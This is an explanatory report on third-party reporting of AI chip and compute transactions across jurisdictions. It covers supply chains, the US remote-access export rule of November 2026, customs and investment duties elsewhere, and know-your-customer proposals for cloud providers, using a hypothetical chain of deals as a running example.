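# Third-party reporting of AI compute transactions across jurisdictions

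## What is an AI compute transaction, and why have a third party report it?

An AI compute transaction is any sale, resale, lease, rental or other transfer that gives someone AI chips or the use of them. "Compute" is short for computing power, which companies use to train and run AI systems and trade both as hardware and as a service. Third-party reporting means that a government learns about the transaction from someone other than the party under scrutiny, such as the distributor that sold the servers or the data centre that rented them out. Because the chips pass through companies in several countries, a single chain of deals can concern several governments, and none of them sees all of it. A system in which intermediaries report compute transactions to every government concerned is still a proposal, although parts of it are already law, notably in US export rules.

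### From the designer to the rented hour

An AI chip is a processor built for the enormous numbers of simple calculations that AI needs. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips, and analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", based on its H100. Buyers usually get chips in servers, often eight to a server, rather than as loose chips. They install the servers by the hundred or the thousand in a data centre, a building that supplies power, cooling and fast connections. One eight-chip Nvidia system draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

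This bulk is a large part of why compute interests regulators. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or data set at almost no cost, but not a chip. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, and whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Sastry and colleagues add that only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. They also note that satellite images reveal most large data centres (though an operator could hide one underground) but don't show whose work runs inside. To learn that, a government depends on what the owner records and passes on.

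Nvidia designs its chips, and a fabricator, usually TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures them. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo then put the chips into servers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some end customers buy directly from the designer, some from a server builder, and some through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors, among them TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They supply resellers, which are numerous, mostly smaller and spread around the world. The company that installs the servers may use them itself or, as a cloud provider, rent them to customers who use them remotely.

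The first buyer's address is therefore a poor guide to where the hardware ends up. NVIDIA, the company at the head of the chain, estimated in its fiscal year 2026 accounts that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. A government that treated the address on the first invoice as the destination would place most of that hardware on the wrong continent.

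### Which deals move a machine

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has made nearly every kind of compute transaction. In November 2026 the United States barred it from buying advanced chips, citing the risk of illegal diversion to China. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the company said it was investigating whether it had complied with export controls. Reuters reviewed internal records with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes the largest.

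A **sale** transfers both the machine and the title to it. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded an order for 2,362 H100 servers from a Californian supplier at US$578 million, or roughly US$245,000 a server. A **resale** is a sale by an earlier buyer. Avellar and Grunewald explain that US law holds the chip designer or server builder responsible for what happens after a distributor resells only if that company had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

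Under a **lease**, the customer receives the machine but the lessor still owns it, so a list of owners would not show who holds it. Leasing space for chips, rather than the chips themselves, falls outside the definition of a compute transaction. For example, Megaspeed's records include a seven-year, US$897 million agreement with a Malaysian company, YTL DC South, for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The agreement supplies a building with power but no chips, although the landlord may well know when the servers arrive.

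A customer that rents computing time connects over a network, sends its own code and data, and gets the results back. Nothing physical moves, so no customs officer handles the delivery. One agreement in the Megaspeed records, worth US$1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of capacity under the company's dealings with Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. (A petaflop here means a thousand trillion calculations per second.) The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civil and military uses, advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. A data centre abroad could therefore rent out chips to a customer to whom nobody could have shipped them without a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm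 Wiley, describes how a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed this exemption but did not end it.

**Transfers within a company group** can take either form. Megaspeed's records contain a US$44 million internal agreement for 200 servers and about US$300 million of cloud-service agreements between its Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue against exempting internal transfers, because an AI company that owns its data centres could then escape any rule by calling its use "internal".

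The **sale of model output** is the hardest to classify. Someone who pays for a chatbot's answers is paying for chips to run, but does not choose what they compute. Heim and colleagues count a company as a compute provider if its customers can decide for themselves what to run, and they exclude services that sell access to ready-made models. This exclusion matters less than it might seem, because the company selling the answers must itself have bought or rented chips, and that earlier deal is a compute transaction. The distinction is less clear when a customer can retrain the seller's model on its own data.

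The entries in the Megaspeed records add up to about US$13.3 billion, but that sum mixes deposits, amendments, loans and overlapping deals. Reuters had the company's internal records but still could not establish which transactions went through, who ultimately used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the US licences that some deals may have required. One firm's records left these questions open, which is a reason to want a second record of the same deal from someone else.

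### Reporting, auditing and licensing

In self-reporting, the regulated party describes its own conduct, as when an AI developer tells a regulator how much compute it used to train a model. Heim and colleagues doubt that governments can rely on this, because developers have growing incentives to obscure the answer. A third-party report comes from another participant in the deal, such as an employer who tells the tax office what it paid a worker. Banks play a similar role in fighting money laundering, and a cloud provider is well placed to do the same for compute because it already meters its customers' use to bill them. However, the provider is hardly neutral, since it wants to keep the customers it reports on.

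Reporting also goes further than keeping records, which many companies hand over only when an authority asks. Heim and colleagues think record-keeping will often be enough, with unprompted reports for special cases such as a very large training run.

In an audit, an outsider examines the books or the premises. Audits depend on reporting more than they compete with it. Avellar and Grunewald observe that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there. They also propose that BIS accredit private auditors to check exports, but this scheme does not yet exist.

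Licensing requires permission in advance, so an official can stop a deal by refusing a licence, which a report alone cannot do. But a government can waive a licence requirement in exchange for reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but waives the requirement for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that certain reports reach the government.

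### What the records would be for

Export control is the most pressing use. Epoch AI, a research institute, added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the compute that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Epoch treats this figure as neither an upper nor a lower bound, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and other smuggling may have gone undetected. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, attributes China's success in getting restricted chips partly to gaps in coordination between jurisdictions. Shared reports are meant to close such gaps. Reports could also help governments oversee large training runs. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than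 10^26 operations, and a cloud provider's figures could have shown whether any developer had failed to do so. A tax authority would want to know the price and the place of supply. States that agreed to limit AI development would want to know how much compute each of them held, and Avellar and Grunewald regard export checks as a chance to try out methods for such an agreement. The facts required depend on the purpose. For example, an export official needs the name of the customer's parent company, but a treaty inspector counting chips by country would not.

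Sastry and colleagues sketched two of the central proposals in 2024: an international registry of AI chips, and compulsory reports from cloud providers and developers on the compute used in training. According to the summary in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors would check the registry regularly. The researchers called their ideas exploratory and acknowledged that a registry might create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

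### A running example

Later sections return to the following hypothetical case. A US designer sells 1,000 H100-class chips to a server builder in Taiwan. The builder installs them in 125 servers and sells the servers to a distributor in Singapore, which resells them to a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre rents all the servers to an Irish company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a sixth country. This is a modest order by industry standards. At the price per server in Megaspeed's records, the hardware would cost about US$31 million, and it would draw about 1.3 megawatts.

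| Step | What passes | Companies that see it | Governments with a claim to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer sells to server builder | 1,000 chips and the title to them | Designer, builder | United States, Taiwan |
| Builder sells to distributor | 125 servers and the title to them | Builder, distributor, freight company | Taiwan, Singapore, United States |
| Distributor sells to data centre | The same servers and title | Distributor, data centre, freight company | Singapore, Malaysia, United States |
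| Data centre rents to Irish company | Computing time only | Data centre, Irish company | Malaysia, Ireland, and the United States if the parent's country is one it restricts |
| Parent directs the Irish company | Possibly nothing on paper | Irish company, parent | Ireland, the parent's country, and the United States on the same condition |

No company appears in every row. The designer is not involved after the first sale, and the data centre operator, who knows the most about how the chips are used, may know little about how they reached Singapore. The United States appears in every row, even though a Taiwanese fabricator probably made the chips and they need not enter the country. It claims jurisdiction based on the origin of the technology, a principle US agencies summarise as "the law follows the goods". Malaysia has a claim because the machines are on its territory and use its electricity,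 and Ireland has one because the customer is registered there.

One government does not have to accept another's claim. Singapore acts against companies that break its own laws, but it has said that it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries" (AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia*, 2026). The distributor in the example could therefore owe Washington a report that its own government would not make it file.

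Ownership is the hardest part of the chain to trace. The data centre's operator knows its customer's name and how many hours the customer used, but it learns of a parent company only by asking or searching. A search can lead only to another company with the same officers. Singapore business filings, for example, show that Megaspeed is wholly owned by Swiftdata, which is also registered in Singapore, dates from October 2023, and lists the same two officers.

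The customer's owner can also change while the hardware stays where it is. Suppose that a year into the rental, a Chinese group buys the Irish company. The November rule covers access above a set amount of computing power for companies whose ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Renting 1,000 H100s to one customer exceeds that amount. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also applies to changes of use after the original export. The data centre would probably need a licence to continue the rental, even though it still sends the monthly invoice to the same address in Ireland. The designer, the builder and the distributor would have no reason to notice the change. The data centre might notice if it had asked its customer to report changes of owner, or if it checked for them itself.

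## What must be reported to governments today?

No government requires companies to report compute transactions as such. Companies file licence applications, customs declarations, tax invoices and a few special reports, each for its own purpose and usually with one government. The United States requires the most reporting, and since November 2026 its requirements have also covered data centres abroad.

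### The November 2026 rule

Even before November, an exporter needed a US licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company had its buildings. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that BIS issued in May, dates this requirement to November 2023 and notes that it holds even if the recipient is in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia. The requirement did not extend to rented time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose of the new rule as bringing the controls on remote access into line with those on shipment. (The rule uses "super intelligence" where most people write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

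The rule applies to the chips, not the rental contract. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a country needs a licence if they know the chips will serve a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to or for companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip power, or roughly 760 H100s. BIS decides each application on its merits.

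The duty is wider than the threshold suggests. According to Morrison Foerster, the count runs across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance their workloads as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the chips between two buildings. Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the duty either. US export rules normally exempt foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American content, but this control has no such exemption.

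A rental is exempt from the licence requirement if the customer uses the chips for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Two Chinese customers could therefore rent identical servers in the same building, and only one rental would require an application. An official who knew only the number of chips and the name of the parent company could not tell whether the operator had broken the rule.

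When the use of the chips changes after delivery, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, even if they took no part in the original export. The Malaysian operator in the running example may never have dealt with an American company, but it would have to apply to the Bureau once its customer had a Chinese parent company.

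Data centres already providing such services when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the May guidance had assured genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, they need not stop using the chips they held. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. This dispute could affect how many operators apply for a licence, because applying discloses that they have been serving a Chinese-owned customer.

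Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the embargoed countries or Macau, but this duty does not itself require them to report what they find. If a data centre operator finds that a customer has a Chinese parent, it must apply for a licence or refuse the business. If it finds none, it keeps its records and goes ahead, and no official learns that the rental took place. BIS therefore cannot tell a thorough search that found nothing from a poor one, at least until it asks for the operator's files.

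### The exemption that depends on reports

BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced and which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The replacement rule restored the older licence requirements for certain groups of countries and added five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips. Its only true reporting duty for compute transactions is a condition of the exemption for American-headquartered recipients in those five countries, which applies only if the supplier reports.

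According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file the report. This makes it a third-party report, because the seller files it rather than the American cloud company that benefits from the exemption. The report replaces the description of the deal that BIS would have received in a licence application. But a seller knows only what it shipped and to whom, and it usually doesn't know who will rent the servers a year later.

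To put the condition into effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended part 743 of its regulations, on special reports, and part 762, on records. Under a much older duty in *Part 743*, as it stood in March 2026, exporters had to report twice a year on certain goods, software and technology controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on exports of arms and dual-use goods. That duty expressly excluded re-exports, so it would not have covered a server's shipment from Taiwan to Singapore or its onward shipment to Malaysia. The new condition applies to re-exporters and transferors, so it covers transactions in the countries where most of the hardware changes hands.

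BIS had already placed a reporting duty at the other end of the supply chain. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) covers foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and the firms that package and test the chips. It added reports on transactions with newer customers, whom BIS considers more likely to be fronts for someone else. A foundry does not have to file these reports when it makes chips for a long-established designer. A January 2026 rule on sales to China also requires licence applicants to list remote users who are in any of eight countries or have parent companies there (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which shows that BIS can ask a seller for the names of renters.

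### The ordinary export filing

Most goods leaving the United States must be reported to the government, whether or not they need a licence. The Census Bureau and the customs service collect these reports, called Electronic Export Information, through the Automated Export System. The Foreign Trade Regulations require a report when goods of one type in a shipment are worth more than $2,500, or at any value if the goods need a licence. A single AI server is worth about a hundred times that amount.

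The filing lists the American seller, the foreign recipient and any intermediate recipient. It also lists the type, quantity and value of the goods, the destination country, the export-control classification, and the licence or exemption the exporter relies on. The filer must submit it 24 hours before loading for sea shipments and two hours before departure for air cargo. The system returns a number, which the carrier needs before taking the goods.

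Freight forwarders, the companies that arrange transport for others, file a large share of these reports. In a standard export, the American seller is responsible for the filing and may authorise a forwarder to submit it. In a "routed" export, the foreign buyer controls the shipment and appoints an American agent, who files on the buyer's behalf. The seller must give that agent the facts only the seller knows, such as the goods' value and origin, and may later ask to see what the agent filed based on those facts.

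Filing by forwarders is the closest existing model for a specialised filing firm in the compute trade, and it works at enormous scale. Its weakness is that the forwarder mostly passes on what its client has told it. The forwarder may see a crate and a packing list, but it has rarely opened the crate or met the final customer. The filer can also enter "reseller" as the type of recipient, and no one is required to update the entry when the reseller finds a buyer.

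The filing also covers only shipments that leave the United States. If the Californian supplier in Megaspeed's records shipped its servers from California, someone should have filed for each shipment. If it shipped them from a factory in Taiwan, no filing was required, even though American export controls still applied. Rentals of computing time don't require a filing either.

### What became of the 2023 order

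The United States once planned to collect far more. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report large training runs. It also required any company that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

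An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the 2023 order's threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. The 1,000 chips in the running example would have reached 1% of that. The order was meant to find the few sites able to train the most powerful models. The November 2026 rule applies from about 760 chips because it is meant to keep particular customers from accessing even much smaller amounts of compute.

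All of these were self-reports. In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports on training runs and clusters quarterly and raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had completed the regulation, and the scheme lapsed.

### The proposal to make cloud providers report

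In January 2024, following another instruction in the order, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report some of those customers' activities. This was closer to third-party reporting.

The first half of the proposal would have required each provider to run a customer identification programme. Providers would have collected and checked customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and established who really owned each corporate customer. They would also have had to hold their foreign resellers to the same standard and certify their programmes to the department every year. Customers' details would mostly have stayed with the provider.

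The other half was a reporting requirement. If a foreign customer's transaction resulted or could result in the training of a large AI model usable for malicious cyber activity, the provider would have had 15 days to tell the department who the customer was and that the training was under way. A foreign reseller would have had to inform the American provider, which would have passed the information to the department.

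The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but did not issue a final rule. The proposal's customer identification requirement goes back to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, which remained in place when the Biden order was revoked in 2025. The requirement to report training runs came from the Biden order and lost its legal basis with the revocation. A future administration could therefore revive the identification requirement more easily than the reporting requirement.

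Even if it had taken effect, the proposal would not have covered the rental in the running example, because it applied only to American providers and resellers of their services. The data centre in Malaysia is neither. The November rule covers that data centre's operator, but it requires an application only when the customer's parent company is one the rule restricts. The abandoned proposal applied to fewer companies but would have required them to check a wider range of customers.

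### Bills before Congress

Two pending bills would change who has to tell the US government about chips after they have left the seller.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to be equipped with location verification before export. As introduced, it would also require a company with an export licence or other authorisation to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was not at its declared location, had gone to another user, or had been tampered with. The seller's duty would therefore continue after the sale. The seller would not have to look for such information, but location checks would tend to provide it.

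The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to a chip in the same way as its export. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS now regulates rentals indirectly, by treating a new use of the hardware as something that needs a licence, and a company could put the remote access rule at risk by challenging this reading in court. The bill would not itself require reporting, but it would give BIS the legal authority to regulate rentals directly and attach a reporting condition to them, much as it has done for shipments to American companies in the five countries.

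Congress has also used the annual defence bill to make chip policy. The version enacted in December 2025 left out the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chip sellers offer their products to American buyers before exporting them to countries of concern. In early December 2026, lawmakers had not decided which chip controls, if any, to include in this year's bill.

### Duties outside the United States

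Other governments collect a good deal of information about the same machines, mainly through customs. They now have another reason to want it, because BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule may face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing in the US export-control system.

**Malaysia** has gone furthest among the countries in the example. In July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transhipping or transiting high-performance US-origin AI chips needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that goods outside the official control list will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Chips that stay in Malaysia do not need this permit. The importer files a customs declaration, but no one has to tell the trade ministry who uses the chips.

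In a letter to the US commerce secretary, Cotton (2025) praised Malaysian officials for acting but called the country a high-risk point for diversion. He suggested that the United States help Malaysia screen foreign investment and the true owners of its many new data-centre companies. This screening would give the Malaysian government information about the operators, but not about their tenants or customers.

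Malaysia's tax authority may already have more information about rentals than its trade ministry. Under the country's electronic invoicing system, companies above a modest turnover submit their invoices, including those to foreign customers, to the Inland Revenue Board for validation. The data centre in the example would submit the Irish company's name, a description of the service and the price. It would not have to state the number of chips or the customer's parent company, and a tax official would have no reason to look for either.

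**Singapore** requires a customs permit before goods are exported. Traders apply through TradeNet, a national electronic system, and often have a specialised declaring agent file for them, as American exporters do with freight forwarders. Goods on Singapore's own strategic list need a further permit. Goods not on that list may need no permit if they only change ships inside one free trade zone and a single transport document covers the whole journey, so a consignment can pass through the port without a detailed declaration. Singapore's ministries announced no new reporting duty after the November rule. They said they were consulting affected companies and "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get round other countries' laws, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reported.

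**Taiwan** requires an export declaration, which a customs broker may file, and a permit for goods that its Foreign Trade Act calls "strategic high-tech commodities." In June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted recipients, so Taiwanese suppliers need approval to sell them such goods. A seller has to check the buyer it knows of, which in the example is a distributor in Singapore.

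**The European Union** has separate rules for the hardware, the building and the model. Exporters of listed dual-use goods need authorisation from a member state. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy use, water use and other measures of efficiency to a European database every year. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after training passes 10^25 operations. At a typical 40% of their top speed, the 1,000 chips in the example would need almost ten months to reach that threshold. None of these rules requires the owner of the chips to report who rented them.

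**The United Kingdom** also relies on export licences and customs declarations. In addition, under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor who acquires more than a quarter of a business in certain sensitive fields, including AI and computing hardware, must notify the government and wait for clearance. Ireland has had a similar law since January 2025. It applies to buyers from outside the EU and covers deals worth at least €2 million in areas that include critical technologies.

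These investment laws matter because they cover changes of ownership, which chip sellers are least likely to notice. If the Chinese group in the example had to notify the Irish government of its purchase, the government would learn of the new parent company before the deal closed. But the procedure would not prompt Irish officials to ask about servers in Malaysia or alert the company running them.

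**China** requires import and export declarations, which customs brokers often file, and since December 2024 a single set of regulations has governed its export licences for dual-use goods. In May 2025, the industry ministry published a plan to connect the country's public computing resources under common standards and identifiers, to help customers find spare capacity. Giving each pool of compute a standard identifier would also provide part of what the government would need for a chip registry, and it could add reporting later with little extra effort.

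### The duties applied to the running example

The table covers a case in which the Singaporean distributor and the Malaysian data centre are locally owned, so the exemption for American companies does not apply, and a foundry in Taiwan made the chips. Here the November rule considerably changes the middle of the chain but leaves the beginning and end much as they were. Singapore and Malaysia are among the five added countries, so the server builder and the distributor each need US authorisation for a delivery that previously needed it only if they knew of a restricted user. One licence may cover both deliveries if the parties know the final destination from the start.

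| Step | What someone must file | What no government receives |
|---|---|---|
| Designer sells 1,000 chips to the server builder in Taiwan | Ordinary tax and company accounts. The chips do not leave Taiwan, so there is no export filing in either country | Any report of the sale as a compute transaction |
| Builder sells 125 servers to the distributor in Singapore | Licence application to BIS; export declaration in Taiwan; import permit application in Singapore | A later buyer's name, if the distributor has not yet found one |
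| Distributor sells the servers to the data centre in Malaysia | Licence application to BIS, unless an earlier licence covers the sale; export permit application in Singapore; import declaration in Malaysia | Confirmation that the servers were installed and stayed there |
| Data centre rents the servers to the Irish company | Electronic invoice to Malaysia's tax authority. Licence application to BIS only if the ultimate parent is in Macau or an embargoed country | The number of chips rented and the customer's ultimate parent, if no licence is needed |
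| Parent directs how the Irish company uses the compute | Nothing specific to compute, unless the company trains a model large enough to notify under the EU's AI Act | Who decides what the chips run |
| A Chinese group buys the Irish company during the rental | Investment notification in Ireland, if the deal meets the legal tests; licence application to BIS by the data centre if the rental continues | Any notice to Malaysia that control of the customer has changed |

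## Who in the supply chain could do the reporting?

Companies already hold most of the facts that governments lack about the running example. The server builder has the serial numbers, the distributor has the buyer's name, and the data centre bills its customer for every hour. These types of company differ in how much of the chain they see, how many firms a government would have to supervise, and how much business they could lose by reporting honestly.

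### Companies that handle the hardware

A fabricator such as TSMC knows how many chips it has made for each designer. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could check everyone else's reports against those factories' production totals. Fabricators already give BIS some of this information in what Avellar and Grunewald describe as quarterly reports on certain chip designers. But a fabricator loses track of a chip long before anyone knows which data centre will use it.

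The designer knows who first buys its chips but, until now, has known little about what happens to them afterward. Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange signals with Nvidia's servers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that such a system would cost under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. A designer could use it to report that a chip sold for use in Malaysia was responding too slowly to be there. The system would not detect a chip packed in a crate or reveal who was renting a chip.

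Server builders are the first to link particular chips to a particular machine and delivery address. Avellar and Grunewald name five such builders. A builder may also hear about its machines after delivery, when parts fail. About 0.45% of these chips need replacing each year, which would be four or five of the 1,000 in the running example.

A builder's own staff can also get around the checks. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to convince inspectors that the real servers had never left.

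Designers and builders have a legal reason not to examine deals too closely, because they are liable for a later diversion only if they had "knowledge" of it, and anything they learn can add to their liability. BIS tries to counter this by requiring companies to ask questions when a deal shows warning signs and by forbidding them to avoid information deliberately. A reporting duty would help only if companies were also penalized for failing to report.

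A distributor knows both its supplier and its buyer. A government could supervise the few large distributors fairly easily. Supervising the many small resellers they supply would be harder, but those resellers are more likely to know where a diverted server went. An honest reseller has little to lose by reporting, but one that profits from diversion would be reporting its own offence.

Freight forwarders could report where shipments go. Their transport documents list the sender and recipient, and the carrier's tracking data show where the crate went, even if the seller's invoice lists a different destination. A forwarder earns its fee regardless of who ends up with the machines, so it may have less to lose than the seller from reporting accurately. However, there are thousands of forwarders, and none of them knows whether the servers are still at the delivery address a week later.

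### Landlords and cloud providers

The data centre in the running example owns its servers and rents them out. Many others supply only space, power and cooling, and their tenants bring the machines. These data centres know who their tenants are, when the equipment arrived and how much electricity it draws, but not who the tenants' customers are. A cloud provider knows who rents its servers and for how long.

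For this reason, proposals for overseeing AI through compute have concentrated on cloud providers. Heim and colleagues give them four roles. As securers, they protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store customers' identities and usage so investigators can trace incidents. As verifiers, they check customers' claims, for instance that a customer who declared several small training runs was not carrying out a single large run. As enforcers, they refuse or withdraw service, perhaps until a customer proves it has notified the government of a training run.

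Most of the figures come from the provider's bills. Renting 1,000 chips for 30 days comes to 720,000 chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of its top speed, the Irish company has used about 10^24 operations. The 40% is an assumption. The bill alone gives only an upper limit of about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, which is the total if every chip ran at top speed throughout. A provider can narrow the estimate with counters on the chips, power readings and the traffic between servers. The traffic also shows which machines worked together.

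Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell a large training run from a service answering users' questions. Providers could not tell what data the customer trained on without access to its code or data, which Heim and colleagues reject giving them. Some chips have a protected area that could let a customer prove selected facts about its work without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this method in commercial use.

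A provider that reports honestly risks losing customers to a less strict competitor abroad, which is one reason Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt the same rules. But a provider that hides a restricted customer risks losing its supply of American chips. For a data centre in Malaysia, losing access to Nvidia's next product could do much more harm than losing one tenant.

### A customer-identification scheme for compute

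The idea of using cloud providers in this way draws heavily on banking. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) adapted the checks banks run on their customers, an approach Microsoft had also recommended. They argued that rented compute is easier to control than exported chips, because a provider can cut off access at any time but nobody can recall a chip.

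Under this scheme, a provider would collect a corporate customer's name, proof of incorporation, directors and tax number. It would also collect the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of each person who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would then check these details against official registers, ask what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. After that, it would watch for changes in use and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs of high risk include unclear funding, links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need.

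Egan and Heim proposed starting these checks at the amount of compute used to train models such as GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The Irish company would need about 19 months to reach that level, so it could rent all 1,000 chips for a year without coming under the scheme. An operator covered by both this scheme and the November rule would have to track total use for the scheme and available computing power for the rule.

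Customers could try to stay below the threshold by dividing their work among several providers, much as bank customers split cash deposits to avoid the US reporting threshold of $10,000. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to detect this, but noted that US competition law might prevent it. Heim and colleagues later suggested that each provider estimate a customer's computing speed as well as its total computation. A provider might then notice a customer training one model in stages at several providers because of its speed, even if its total at each one stayed below the threshold.

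Egan and Heim expected low costs because their scheme would affect only a few large, well-resourced providers. Megaspeed's deals show that a much less familiar company can become a large buyer. The US government's 2024 proposal went further by requiring identity checks on all foreign cloud customers. Heim and colleagues report criticism that these checks would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American competitiveness.

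Avellar and Grunewald have since added an audit in which providers would add up the operations each customer used, compare the total with the hours billed, and report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The November rule came later and does not require these totals.

### Where the operators come from

A government can make demands on its own companies abroad and on foreign companies in its territory. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), Richardson, Yi and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States to see how often the two kinds of demand would compete.

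| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% |
| China, including projects inside China | 8% | 5% |
| The host country, other than China | 10% | 11% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | Close to zero |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies ran a minority of the projects, but those projects made up nearly half of the US$360 billion investment. They also made up 56% of the value of projects with reported AI uses. Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. They calculate that the US government could claim some authority over about 76% of that capacity (the 54% at home plus 48% of the remaining 46%).

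This figure is rough because investment is an imperfect measure of computing power, the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, and Chinese projects are probably under-represented. The researchers also began by searching for "sovereign compute" projects and partnerships with large companies, which may have favoured big American announcements. They count both companies that run the building and companies that provide cloud services as operators, so some of the American operators may only run the building and be unable to report how anyone used the chips.

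A system that assigned each data centre only to its host country would miss much of the United States' influence. The host government would often be requesting reports from an American company, which the US government could ask as a domestic company.

### When a company trains on its own chips

Meta uses its data centres mostly for its own work. Google designs AI chips, installs them in its own data centres and trains its own models on them. In 2024, Heim and colleagues observed that the most advanced AI research was taking place at large data-centre owners or in partnership with them. So third-party reporting is weakest for some of the companies whose training runs governments most want to know about.

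Both cloud proposals try to include these companies. Egan and Heim suggest that they monitor and record their internal use as they would a customer's. But this is self-reporting, because the cloud division has the same shareholders and chief executive as the AI division it reports on. Outsiders can establish how much computing power the company has, but it is much harder for them to find out how the company uses it.

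If a company bought 100,000 H100s, its chip supplier could report the number, the model, the delivery dates and the address. At 40% of their top speed, these chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A government would therefore know that the company could complete a training run of the size covered by the 2023 executive order within a month, but not whether it had done so or had used the chips to run a chatbot instead. If the company designed the chips itself, the only outside suppliers that knew how many it had would be the fabricator and the firms that packaged and assembled the hardware.

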